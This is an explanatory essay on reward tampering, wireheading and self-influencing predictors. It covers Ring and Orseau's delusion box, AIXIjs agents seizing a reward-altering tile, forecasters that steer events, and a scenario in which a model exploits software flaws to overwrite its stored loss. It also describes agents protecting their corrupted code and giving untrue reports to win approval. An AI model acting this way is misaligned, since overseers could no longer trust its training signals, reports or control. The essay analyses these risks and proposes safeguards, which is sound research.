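Modern neural networks mostly use backpropagation, which calculates how much each internal number contributed to an outcome and adjusts it accordingly. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. A part that contributes nothing gets no credit. But exact credit causes a different problem when it reaches the part that perceives the world.

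Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), illustrates this with Ned, a man whose brain a designer has rebuilt. Whenever something very bad happens to Ned, backpropagation edits connections throughout his brain to make the bad signal less likely in similar situations. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

The update makes camping there less appealing, as the designer intended. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce the bad signal, and backpropagation correctly identifies its causes, since Ned would not have been frightened if he hadn't seen the spider. But only the first change makes him less likely to encounter one. To an observer, he would seem to run into fewer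 spiders but be bitten just as often.

The same thing happens with the two routes if the actor's update can reach the estimates. The actor is trained to raise its expected value, which at an even split is 0.5 × A's estimate + 0.5 × B's estimate. Adding 0.1 to either estimate raises this total by 0.05, however the trips turned out. Gradient ascent on the total will therefore inflate both estimates, even if the agent never touches its own memory.

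Byrnes argues that brains avoid wishful thinking in much the same way as Demski's two-layer picture. In his view, low-level sensory processing learns from prediction alone. The brainstem and hypothalamus calculate the reward signals and hardly learn at all, while regions that help with the calculation, such as the amygdala, have their own training signals. This is an interpretation of neuroscience rather than a new experiment, so it supports the design but doesn't establish that brains need it. Byrnes also describes a drawback: a walker may know that a narrow footbridge is safe and still turn back, because the brainstem doesn't respond to that knowledge.

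His argument extends beyond predictors. He describes an AI system that designs solar panels and also reports to people on what it is doing. If one reward trains both activities, the system may come to say whatever gets its design accepted, whether or not it is true. He would train the reports with a separate signal. Designers often rely on an agent's reports to find out whether anything has gone wrong, so if the actor's reward also trains those reports, they need an independent check like everything else on the list.

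### Control of inputs and the delusion box

An actor can control what the predictor receives without changing the predictor or its training. The mildest form is choosing where to look, which every agent has to do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the extreme form, the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. Every true observation passes through a small program, which the agent can rewrite as part of each action. The program initially leaves observations unchanged.

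Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would do with such a box. An agent that seeks reward would set the reward in every observation to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability that it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields a reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most

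P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.83 for an agent that always takes route A and earns 0.8. It is about 0.59 for an agent that is stuck on route B and earns 0.3, so an agent that is doing badly needs less evidence before it switches. These are upper limits, and an agent that expects to do less well without the box would switch sooner.

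An agent that seeks a goal would make the box show that the goal had been reached, if that was quicker than actually reaching it. An agent that seeks correct predictions would make the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The second agent matters most for Demski's proposal, because it seeks only accuracy and still cuts itself off from real observations. Seeking accuracy protects a predictor's learning only if the predictor doesn't also choose actions to make its predictions more accurate.

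The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that doesn't consistently use the box. Its goal is to get observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment, and it can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from a sequence it has programmed itself.

Some of these delusions would also be easier for an observer to detect than others. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker replace what they observe, so they no longer see the world accurately, and a few questions about their surroundings should expose them. The reward seeker only needs to change its reward. It still observes everything else correctly, so it might pass every test of its knowledge even though its reward is unrelated to its task.

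Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments and prove them only where they could. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in which Hibbard proposed basing reward on a model of the world, also notes that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. Hibbard adds that knowledge seeking is too specialised a goal to be a general remedy. The agents in these arguments also have unlimited computing power. The argument identifies an incentive, but a designer can't use it to predict how soon a real system would act on that incentive.

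A predictor can delude itself if it mistakes the agent's own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so in those records the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is in it. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. Whichever box it picks, it treats the choice as the expert's and becomes certain that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is one half.

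*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reproduces this kind of delusion in a padlock game. A model learned from experts who knew a 15-bit combination, part of which changed from game to game. When the model played alone, it set the constant part correctly, guessed the rest and behaved as if it had opened the lock. Further training on its own games reduced the delusion. This fits the explanation, because the model made its choices in those games without knowing the combination, and it can learn from them that such choices are poor evidence of the combination. An observer would see an agent with this fault act just as confident when it fails as when it succeeds.

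### Direct modification of code and memory

The last path is the most general, because an agent that can edit its own code or memory can reproduce any of the other failures. Majha and colleagues identify six things such an agent can replace: the reward signal and the function that calculates it, the observation signal and the function that produces it, and the agent's current belief and the routine that updates its beliefs. Replacing a signal cuts the connection between a function and its output, while replacing the function keeps that connection but changes how the output is calculated.

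The grid simulations covered the four targets other than beliefs. They ran in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves around a square grid between 7 and 20 tiles wide. It receives a small penalty for each move and a large one for hitting a wall. When it steps onto a dispenser, it has a set probability of receiving a high reward. It knows the layout of the grid except for the dispenser's position. It chooses moves by simulating possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called its horizon.

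The blue tile has a different effect in each version. In one, stepping on it replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. In another, it changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum. In the other two, it makes the agent see rewarding surroundings wherever it goes, by replacing either the observations or the function that produces them. The more far-sighted agents stepped on the tile in all four versions, but agents with a short horizon sometimes didn't.

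The original demonstration, in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), shows this in a single run. The agent plans six steps ahead and at first searches for the dispenser normally. As soon as the blue tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. Afterwards every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

These experiments confirm the diagrams' predictions about incentives, but they show less about agents' ability to act on them. The designers placed the tile on the grid and made its effect available to the planner, so no agent had to discover how its own reward was calculated or find a way to change it. Majha and colleagues also describe typical runs but don't say how often each kind of agent interfered.

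An agent that has interfered with its own reward may still act to protect itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward seeker with a delusion box can guarantee itself a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives. They argue that, under certain simplifying conditions, its optimal behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. Such an agent might abandon its task but still watch for threats and deal with them competently.

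An agent can change its own parts without corrupting its learning. Majha and colleagues define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if its access to its internal parts changes the set of policies open to it, and they admit that this definition may include some desirable behaviour. For example, an agent might improve its observation function and see the world more clearly. The designer therefore has to check whether each change brings the agent's reading closer to an independent measurement. This requires a measurement, and a copy of the original code, that the agent can't reach.

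### Corruption with and without a plan

Only some of these failures require an agent that foresees the result of interfering. Majha and colleagues, like Ring and Orseau, are mainly interested in agents for which exploiting the design is "the rational choice". In Ned's case nobody plans anything, and his brain just follows an update that makes a bad signal rarer. The bucket brigade's parasites were simple rules that happened to be active at the right time, and the scheme rewarded them for it.

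Planned and unplanned corruption tend to appear at different times. Aslanides's agent walked to the blue tile before it had received any reward there, because its model predicted what the tile would do. An actor that learns only from its own experience has to find the tile by chance first, and then returns to it more and more often. Planned corruption can therefore appear at the first opportunity, even after a long period of good behaviour, while unplanned corruption usually builds up over many updates and leaves a trend in the records. Planned corruption also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, so a test with a short horizon may miss it.

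Switching off learning helps to tell them apart, though not completely. Without further updates, Ned's eyesight would stop getting worse, while a planning agent would still head for the tile. However, an actor that had already learned to visit the tile would also keep going there out of habit. Moving the tile, or offering a different way to interfere, distinguishes the planner from the habitual actor, because only the planner can adjust immediately.

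The remedy also depends on whether the agent plans the corruption. If training produces the corruption without a plan, the designer can change the training, for instance by preventing the actor's updates from changing the predictor or by crediting only the rules that contributed to the result. An agent that plans chooses actions by their expected results, so it can get around such a change in any way still available to it. The designer then has to block its access to the predictor and the measurements, or remove what it would gain by interfering with them. Unplanned corruption may also become planned. If an agent raises an estimate by accident and its world model learns from the episode, it can plan to do the same again.

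## Training a predictor to be accurate without steering events

A forecast that a shop will run out of bread can come true because the shop is short of flour, or because customers heard the forecast and rushed to buy. The forecaster gets the same score either way. In *Partial Agency*, Demski uses "directionality" for the requirement that training should correct the forecasts without influencing the events.

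Training a predictor for accuracy usually means minimising the loss, a number that measures how far its forecasts were from what happened. The loss can be lowered by changing the forecasts to match events or by steering events to match the forecasts. Which of these the training encourages depends on how the training procedure uses the loss.

### Two channels from a forecast to its score

Imagine an agency that publishes a weekly forecast of some event, and whose readers react to it. If the agency announces a probability of q, the event happens with probability

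p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A forecast of 0 leaves the event with a chance of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.8. Only a forecast of 0.5 is accurate, because the event then happens exactly as often as the agency announced. Let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is

L = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

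The forecast affects this loss directly, through q, and indirectly, because p also depends on q. Demski calls the direct influence the legitimate channel and the indirect one illegitimate. (In his example the illegitimate channel runs from one answer to a later question, whereas here it runs from a forecast to the event it is about.) The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as q rises, has one term for each channel:

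dL/dq = 2(q − p) + 0.6(1 − 2q)

A stop-gradient drops the second term. The predictor still learns from real outcomes, but training treats them as unaffected by the forecast. For example, at a forecast of 0.6, the true chance is 0.56. The first term is +0.08 because the forecast is slightly too high, so this term pushes it down. The second is −0.12 because a higher forecast would make the event less uncertain. The full gradient is therefore −0.04, so a learner that follows it raises a forecast that is already too high, while a learner with the stop-gradient lowers it.

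Ordinary case-by-case correction has the same effect without any special rule. Each week it moves q a fraction α of the way towards the outcome, so the average change is α(0.2 − 0.4q), which is positive when q is below 0.5 and negative when q is above it. If α is 0.1 and the forecast starts at 0.9, it averages about 0.55 after fifty weeks and then fluctuates around 0.5. The procedure ignores the illegitimate channel because it does not represent that channel.

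A predictor that did take its influence into account would behave very differently.

| Forecast | True chance of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score, because the expected squared error is the sum of the forecast's inaccuracy, (q − p)², and the event's uncertainty, p(1 − p). Announcing 0 or 1 adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but reduces the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16. A designer who compared two predictors by their average loss would therefore choose the one that steers. Checking how often the event follows each forecast would reveal the steering, since events forecast as certain would happen only 80 per cent of the time.

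### Fixed targets in temporal-difference learning

The critic's usual learning rule, temporal-difference learning, also contains a stop-gradient. The update adds αδ to V(s), where δ is the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s). It treats r + γV(s′) as a fixed target, so it doesn't adjust V(s′), although doing so would also reduce the error.

In 1995 Leemon Baird studied the alternative, which follows the full gradient of the squared error. His residual-gradient method raises V(s) by αδ and lowers V(s′) by αγδ, so the earlier and later estimates move towards each other.

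Suppose a car leaves home and traffic sends it with equal chance onto a clear road, which always brings a reward of 1, or a blocked road, which always brings 0. With no discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for home, 1 for the clear road and 0 for the blocked one. Temporal-difference learning approaches these values. The residual-gradient method, if it learns from one trip at a time, settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. It moves the values of the two roads closer together so that the value changes less when the car leaves home. This reduces the sum of the squared errors on each trip from 0.25 to 0.125, but makes the estimates for both roads wrong.

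Baird's method can avoid this bias by drawing two independent continuations from the same starting point, which lets it distinguish bad luck from a bad estimate. A simulator can provide both, but a car already on the blocked road can't restart the same trip from home to get a second continuation.

With a fixed target, however, training may never settle, because the update doesn't follow the gradient of any single loss. For instance, a network might compute V(s) = w and V(s′) = 2w from one shared number w, in an environment with no rewards, so that the correct value of w is 0. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w. If w is positive, the update raises it, which raises the target even more. A critic trained only on this transition would produce ever larger estimates, while the residual-gradient method would bring w to 0. Many systems reduce the danger by calculating the target from an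 older copy of the critic.

Both methods are still myopic, because neither gives the critic credit for sending the agent down predictable roads.

### Sacrifices that training does not repay

As Demski's question-answering network illustrated, ordinary training doesn't specifically favour a poor answer that makes a later question easier. It could still favour one by coincidence, if the same part of the network gave the poor answer and then answered the later question well, but *Partial Agency* gives a reason to think this wouldn't last. Other parts of the network can also answer the easier question, so they share the credit without having done badly on the first one, much as the parasites in the bucket brigade collected payments they hadn't earned. Meanwhile, training strengthens any part that answers the first question properly. The part that gave the poor answer can therefore lose more on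 the first question than it gains on the later one.

In the comments, Rohin Shah attributed this to the common machine learning assumption that each example is drawn independently from the same source. An algorithm that makes this assumption can't represent how one answer influences the next question. Demski first accepted the explanation, then rejected it because the argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence.

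In a numerical example of his reasoning, a manipulative hypothesis gives the correct answer to the first of each pair of questions a probability of 0.4, while an honest rival gives it 0.5. The manipulation makes the second question easy, so both give its correct answer 0.9. With each pair, the manipulative hypothesis's weight relative to its rival falls by 20%, so after ten pairs it is about a ninth of what it was. Eventually the hypothesis has too little weight to affect the system's answers, and the manipulation stops. Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis's weight using the probability it gave the correct answer, whether or not that hypothesis controlled the output. Reinforcement learning instead credits rewards to the actions the agent took, so it can learn to sacrifice accuracy on one question to make the next easier.

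Later in the *Partial Agency* series, Demski tried to define myopia more exactly. He uses fₙ(i) for the weight that decision n gives to the i-th reward. In absolute myopia, each decision gives a weight of 1 to its own reward and 0 to all others. More generally, a system is myopic if no single set of weights fits all its decisions. An agent that discounts the future at a constant rate isn't myopic in this sense, however steep the rate, because its later decisions weigh any two future rewards in the same proportion as its earlier ones did.

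However, this definition doesn't exclude the steering forecaster. A predictor that values only this week's score is absolutely myopic, but it would still announce 0 or 1 because its forecast affects this week's event. Demski also considered a broader definition, under which a myopic system passes up some changes that would benefit some of its decisions and harm none. This covers a predictor that doesn't exploit the effects of its own forecasts, but it only describes what such a system fails to do. He wasn't satisfied with either definition.

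Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose use of "myopia" had prompted the series, wanted an objective that depends only on the system's output and ignores the consequences of that output. Demski worried that this might not exclude any goals, since one can restate any goal about the world as a goal about outputs by calculating what each output is expected to achieve. Hubinger answered that the calculation must not go through the consequences. The stop-gradient in the forecast example meets this condition because it scores a forecast against the outcome without calculating how the forecast affected the outcome.

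### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A stop-gradient removes the reward for influencing events, but the predictions can still influence them. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with a run on a bank, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn the bank run into a formula. A newspaper's AI system announces a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

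f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

A forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be accurate if the newspaper published it. Such forecasts are fixed points, meaning that the announced probability equals the probability that results from announcing it.

Case-by-case correction moves the predictor towards two of the three accurate forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, and away from the third, 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the true probability is below the forecast, so the forecast falls, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it is above the forecast, so the forecast rises. On average, a predictor that starts at 0.5 will settle at 0.1, where a run is unlikely, and one that starts at 0.7 will settle at 0.9, where a run is likely. Both end up accurate, and neither has any incentive to ruin the bank. A predictor that deliberately minimised its expected squared error would be worse. It would forecast a run with certainty, because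 the true probability would then be 0.946 and the expected error 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either of the two stable forecasts.

Demski's parable in the same series is about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers anyone's questions about the future. Demski asks whether training it for accuracy would lead it to manipulate people. Part of the answer is that it can have this effect without any part of it aiming to. Someone who consults it every morning about their day might follow its predictions a little. As their habits become more regular, the predictions become more confident, and the person follows them more closely. The machine's learning rule only corrects errors, but this feedback makes the user's life easier to predict. If the machine also learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the end result straight away.

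A designer therefore still has to decide which accurate forecast would be acceptable. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a predictor only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. The forecast example has only one, at which the event happens half the time, but nobody has asked whether readers would want that.

### Hypotheses that sabotage their rivals

Demski argues that free riders outcompete manipulators, since they share the benefit if a manipulator makes the world easier to predict. An important exception is a manipulator that makes the world harder to predict for everyone except itself, because free riders don't share that benefit.

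The last post in the *Partial Agency* series calls the result "evolving to extinction", after a pattern in biology. A gene that poisoned the air for the whole species but harmed its carriers slightly less would spread even as the population shrank. Natural selection and Bayes' rule both favour relative success.

Demski imagines a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can write messages in a diagnostic log. People read the log and pay more attention to the hypotheses with more weight. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. On ordinary days both assign a probability of 0.9 to what happens, so their weights don't change. Then one hypothesis writes a message that leads a reader to do something strange. That hypothesis had given the event a probability of 0.9, and the other had given it 0.1. Bayes' rule raises the manipulative hypothesis's weight from 50 to 90 per cent,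 even though the system as a whole gave the event a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for what happens on an ordinary day.

In the extreme case, hypotheses that cause surprising events and predict them correctly come to dominate the system. Demski compares this to a betting market on when public figures will die, where people can profit by arranging the deaths they have bet on.

A commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just a statement, so it can't write messages. That is true of the theory, but a working system may represent its hypotheses as code that does other things as well. Removing the log wouldn't completely solve the problem, because people also act on the predictions themselves. Demski thinks the same effect could still occur without the log, though less clearly.

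He is also cautious about extending the argument to neural networks, which mostly adjust one set of numbers instead of weighing many complete hypotheses. The extension is more plausible if a large network works like a collection of smaller ones and training mainly selects the best of them. The argument is a constructed example, not an observation, and is useful in practice as a warning about predictors that combine many competing models and reward each for beating the others.

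### Outer training loops

Developers often put a second learning process around the one that trains a model. This outer process adjusts the training or decides which models to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether case-by-case training still prevents steering when an outer process is added. They call an incentive "hidden" if steering would improve a learner's score but the learner doesn't learn to steer, and "revealed" if it does.

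In the first of two small tests, a predictor forecasts two quantities that both vary around zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step. Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but can remove all of the other quantity's variance later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the reward on the next step by one point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to count only its current reward, so it was meant to defect. Cooperation would show that it was learning to give up current reward for future reward.

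Models with ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They kept the loss, the reward and the inner learning rule the same, but many learners now failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop, so it can reward actions whose benefits come too late for the inner loop to count. A result from another outer loop, based on REINFORCE, supports this: it produced cooperation only when it summed rewards over more than one step. But population-based training caused failures even with a one-step interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was selecting on a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably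 also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards.

Such a correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also counted only the current reward, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, so the failure is possible but not necessarily common.

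Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next one. This restores the free riders on which Demski's argument depends. The original set-up had none because each learner kept its own environment and got the full benefit of improving it. With swapping, undesired behaviour fell to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in one configuration with a small population and a short interval.

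Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing readers a type of article increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the additional change appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The copies of the service had developed different readerships, so a recommender that suited one didn't necessarily suit the next.

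The researchers built the readers' susceptibility into the simulation, so the simulation can't show how much real news services steer their readers. The two small tests provide stronger evidence because they isolate the effect of the outer loop. They also make Demski's claim that training favours myopia by default less reassuring. A designer has to examine every process that selects among predictors, including selection by people. For example, a company that keeps whichever model had the lowest error last quarter is running an outer loop.

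### Scores that do not reward steering

If the designer can't be sure that a predictor ignores its own influence, another option is to change the scoring rule so that steering events doesn't improve the predictor's score. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is strictly proper as long as forecasts don't affect events. The agency's forecast does affect events, and under squared error, forecasts of 0 and 1 score better than the accurate one.

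Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even if the forecast has only a modest influence and only one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about the kind of influence, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0 or 1. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent.

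The choice of rule still matters. With the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, an agency that steers would announce about 0.83 instead of 1, and the event would happen about 70 per cent of the time. (By symmetry, 0.17 scores equally well.) For yes-or-no events whose response to the forecast has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. One rule that does this for the agency pays

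e^(kq) × (1/k + 1 − q) if the event happens, and e^(kq) × (1/k − q) if it doesn't.

The best forecast is then 0.5 + 1.5/k. If k is 60, the agency announces 0.525, and the true chance is 0.515. But the payments grow by a factor of about 10²⁶ as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, which would make the rule very hard to use in training. For events with more than two outcomes, no rule can make the guarantee arbitrarily tight.

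Chan (2022) also finds in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. He adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Another approach is to ask for a forecast that is conditional on the action taken. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. If distancing always prevents the cases and its absence always leads to them, no unconditional forecast can be correct, but a conditional forecast can be, by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. This forecast still affects what the government does, but once the policy is known, the forecast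 has no further effect on the number of cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the designer knows only which quantities can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast has no such further effect on the outcome.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to give it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules still fail in general to provide one. For example, a driver chooses between two roads and takes whichever has the better forecast. The first road gets the driver there on time with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster sends the driver down the first road and has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the forecaster falsely claims that the first road has only a 0.05 chance but is honest about the second, the driver takes the second, and the expected error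 is 0.09. Nobody tests the false claim, because the driver never takes the first road.

They offer two solutions. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy, so the forecaster loses by sending the driver down the worse road. This works in their decision model, but it makes the predictor share the actor's goal, which Demski's design was meant to avoid. The predictor then also gains from anything that makes outcomes look good.

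The second solution scores only the squared gap between the forecast q and the true probability p, leaving out the uncertainty of the event. Nobody can observe p, but the squared gap can be estimated without bias. If the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) has expected value (q − p)². The agency's expected penalty is then 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0 or 1, so steering the event no longer lowers the penalty. As in Baird's method, the two independent outcomes make it possible to separate error from bad luck.

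The method needs two independent outcomes for the same forecast, which are easy to get when thousands of patients receive it but impossible to get for a single election. The method also doesn't distinguish between accurate forecasts. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.

Designers who control the training may not need a special score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ordinary procedures, including repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent, reach or approach fixed points. An agency that announced 0.9 and then repeatedly replaced its forecast with the observed frequency of the event would announce 0.74, then 0.644, and continue towards 0.5. Each round holds the latest outcomes fixed, as a stop-gradient does.

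### A predictor that targets the stored loss

Both the training methods and the scoring rules rely on the assumption that the score compares forecasts with events. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, questioned this assumption in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser with its own goal, such as a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. Such a model would give good answers to a wide range of questions, because good answers keep the number low. Once it understood the computer well enough, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the software that reads its answers, take control of the machine and overwrite the number.

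The stop-gradient doesn't prevent the model from tampering with the loss, because it controls how training changes the model, not what the finished model tries to achieve. Myopia doesn't prevent it either, since the model could tamper with the loss on the current question without caring about later ones. Demski accepted the point and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than directionality.

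Hubinger replied that this was possible but that he would be very surprised to see it. He expects training to produce goals that are simple and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs. For example, evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would require them to understand what DNA is. Caring about a particular memory location would likewise require a detailed model of the computer. He made an exception for models that deceive their trainers about their goals, which he considered a separate problem.

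Dai answered that a model with a simpler goal wouldn't score as well if the training questions were varied enough, so enough further training might produce the model that cares about the stored loss. He acknowledged that something else, such as a deceptive model, might appear first. Another commenter described how a good goal could change without further training. A model that aims at accurate answers might learn that they always coincide with certain contents of memory, and it might gradually come to aim at those contents instead.

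Hubinger gives a reasonable argument about which goals are likely to emerge early, when a model knows little about the machine it runs on. The argument is less reassuring about models that already understand computers well, because he considered the need for detailed knowledge an obstacle, and these models would have that knowledge from the start. Neither side had experiments that settled how often training produces such a goal. In the meantime, a designer can store the loss and the correct answers on a separate system that the model's output can't reach, and treat that output as untrusted data.

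## Letting goals direct attention without choosing beliefs

Even with a sound training rule and a well-guarded loss, a predictor still depends on the agent's goals, because no real agent can predict everything. A driver choosing between two roads needs forecasts of traffic and ice, but not of the number plates on the cars ahead. The agent has to choose which forecasts to make and how much computation to give each, and only its goals provide a reason to prefer one to another. Using goals this way conflicts with Demski's demand that practical aims stay out of the lower layer.

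The natural compromise is to let the actor choose the questions and the effort, while observations alone determine the answers. Byrnes, replying to Demski, suggested that human brains do roughly this. A person's goals influence where they look, what they read and whom they talk to. Goals also influence which memories the brain replays and, through the chemical acetylcholine, how strongly its predictive parts learn from a given moment. But hard-wired processes also mark things as important, and the person's goals can't easily override them.

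### Where effort turns into belief

Control over the speed of learning looks harmless, because every update still moves the estimate towards what happened. Let the critic's update for a route be

v ← v + mα(r − v)

where v is the estimate and m a multiplier that the actor controls. Suppose the two routes have their usual averages of 0.8 and 0.3, but B now brings 1 on three days in ten and nothing on the others. If the actor sets m before each trip, a higher value makes B's estimate approach 0.3 sooner and fluctuate more around it.

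If the actor can set m after seeing the reward, it can choose the belief. Say it makes m ten times as large on good days as on bad ones. With a small learning rate, B's estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.3 × 10 × (1 − v) = 0.7 × v

This gives v ≈ 0.81, which is above A's 0.8, so the actor learns to take the worse route even though the agent has recorded every reward correctly. Replaying memories of good days ten times as often would have the same effect.

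A designer can prevent this by fixing the multiplier before the outcome is known, or by correcting for the selection afterwards. If the agent replays some days ten times as often, each replay of those days should count a tenth as much. Prioritized experience replay, a common technique that repeats surprising experiences more often, includes this kind of correction.

Neither precaution helps when looking away is itself rewarding. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers a built-in reward function that penalises the sight of a big spider but can't detect one that is nearby but out of view, so the agent feels better when it closes its eyes. The agent may avoid hidden spiders for a while because they resemble visible ones, but it eventually learns that they bring no penalty.

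Byrnes thinks brains solve this with a learned predictor that feeds into the reward function. The predictor generalises from seeing a spider to having reason to believe one is near. That belief then triggers a real penalty, so closing the eyes no longer helps. However, the agent now gains by ceasing to believe the spider is there, a weakness of any reward based on a model of the world. The remedy works only if the actor can't rewrite the predictor.

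### Two signals for one songbird

A designer can also give different parts of an agent different training signals. Byrnes's main example is a songbird. *Dopamine for performance evaluation* describes how a young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, often its father, then spends a couple of months learning to copy it, apparently by trial and error.

*Reward Is Not Enough* discusses what reward should train such a bird, assuming that its brain already has a fixed mechanism for scoring songs. Rewarding better songs teaches the bird which sounds to make. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and the same reward leads to bad choices there. If foraging brings a reward of 0.5, the bird will forage when its song scores 0.2 and it badly needs practice, and practise when its song scores 0.9 and it hardly needs to. Reversing the reward would make practice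 worth 0.8 to the poor singer and 0.1 to the good one, but it would also teach the bird to sing badly.

Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a poor singer that improves very slowly would find practice unrewarding and give up. Byrnes's solution is to reward two parts of the bird differently. The part that controls the song gets a reward for singing well, while the part that allocates time gets a larger reward for practicing when the song is bad. Neither part can be trained properly on the other's signal. Both depend on the scoring mechanism, which neither must be able to change, because a bird that could adjust its own scores would have no need to sing better.

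Byrnes credits the two-signal idea to a 2011 paper by the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg. Later measurements support the first signal. An Asterisk article reports that dopamine neurons in songbirds fire when a note comes closer to the tutor's song or moves further from it. Dopamine is a chemical that brains use to learn from reward. In the experiment described in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025), researchers measured dopamine in a brain region involved in learning motor skills, while a machine learning model scored thousands of attempts at the song.

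Finding a response to the quality of each note doesn't show that a second signal makes practice more attractive to a worse singer. The separation between training signals may also be less fixed than Byrnes's example suggests. According to Asterisk, the circuits that correct a bird's song when it practises alone suppress their error signals when it sings to a mate. The brain could therefore separate its training signals by wiring, by using the same signal differently in different situations, or both.

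### Which parts of the brain the main reward does not train

In Byrnes's wider account, raw perception learns from prediction, and the regions that calculate reward hardly learn at all. *Reward Is Not Enough* also suggests that some higher-level sensory systems, such as the inferotemporal cortex, have a separate reward for discovering and attending to important things, whether good or bad. In the adjustable learning rate example, this would mean a large multiplier for both good and bad days, which leaves the estimate for route B at 0.3. Goals would determine how much the agent learns about the route without making it look better.

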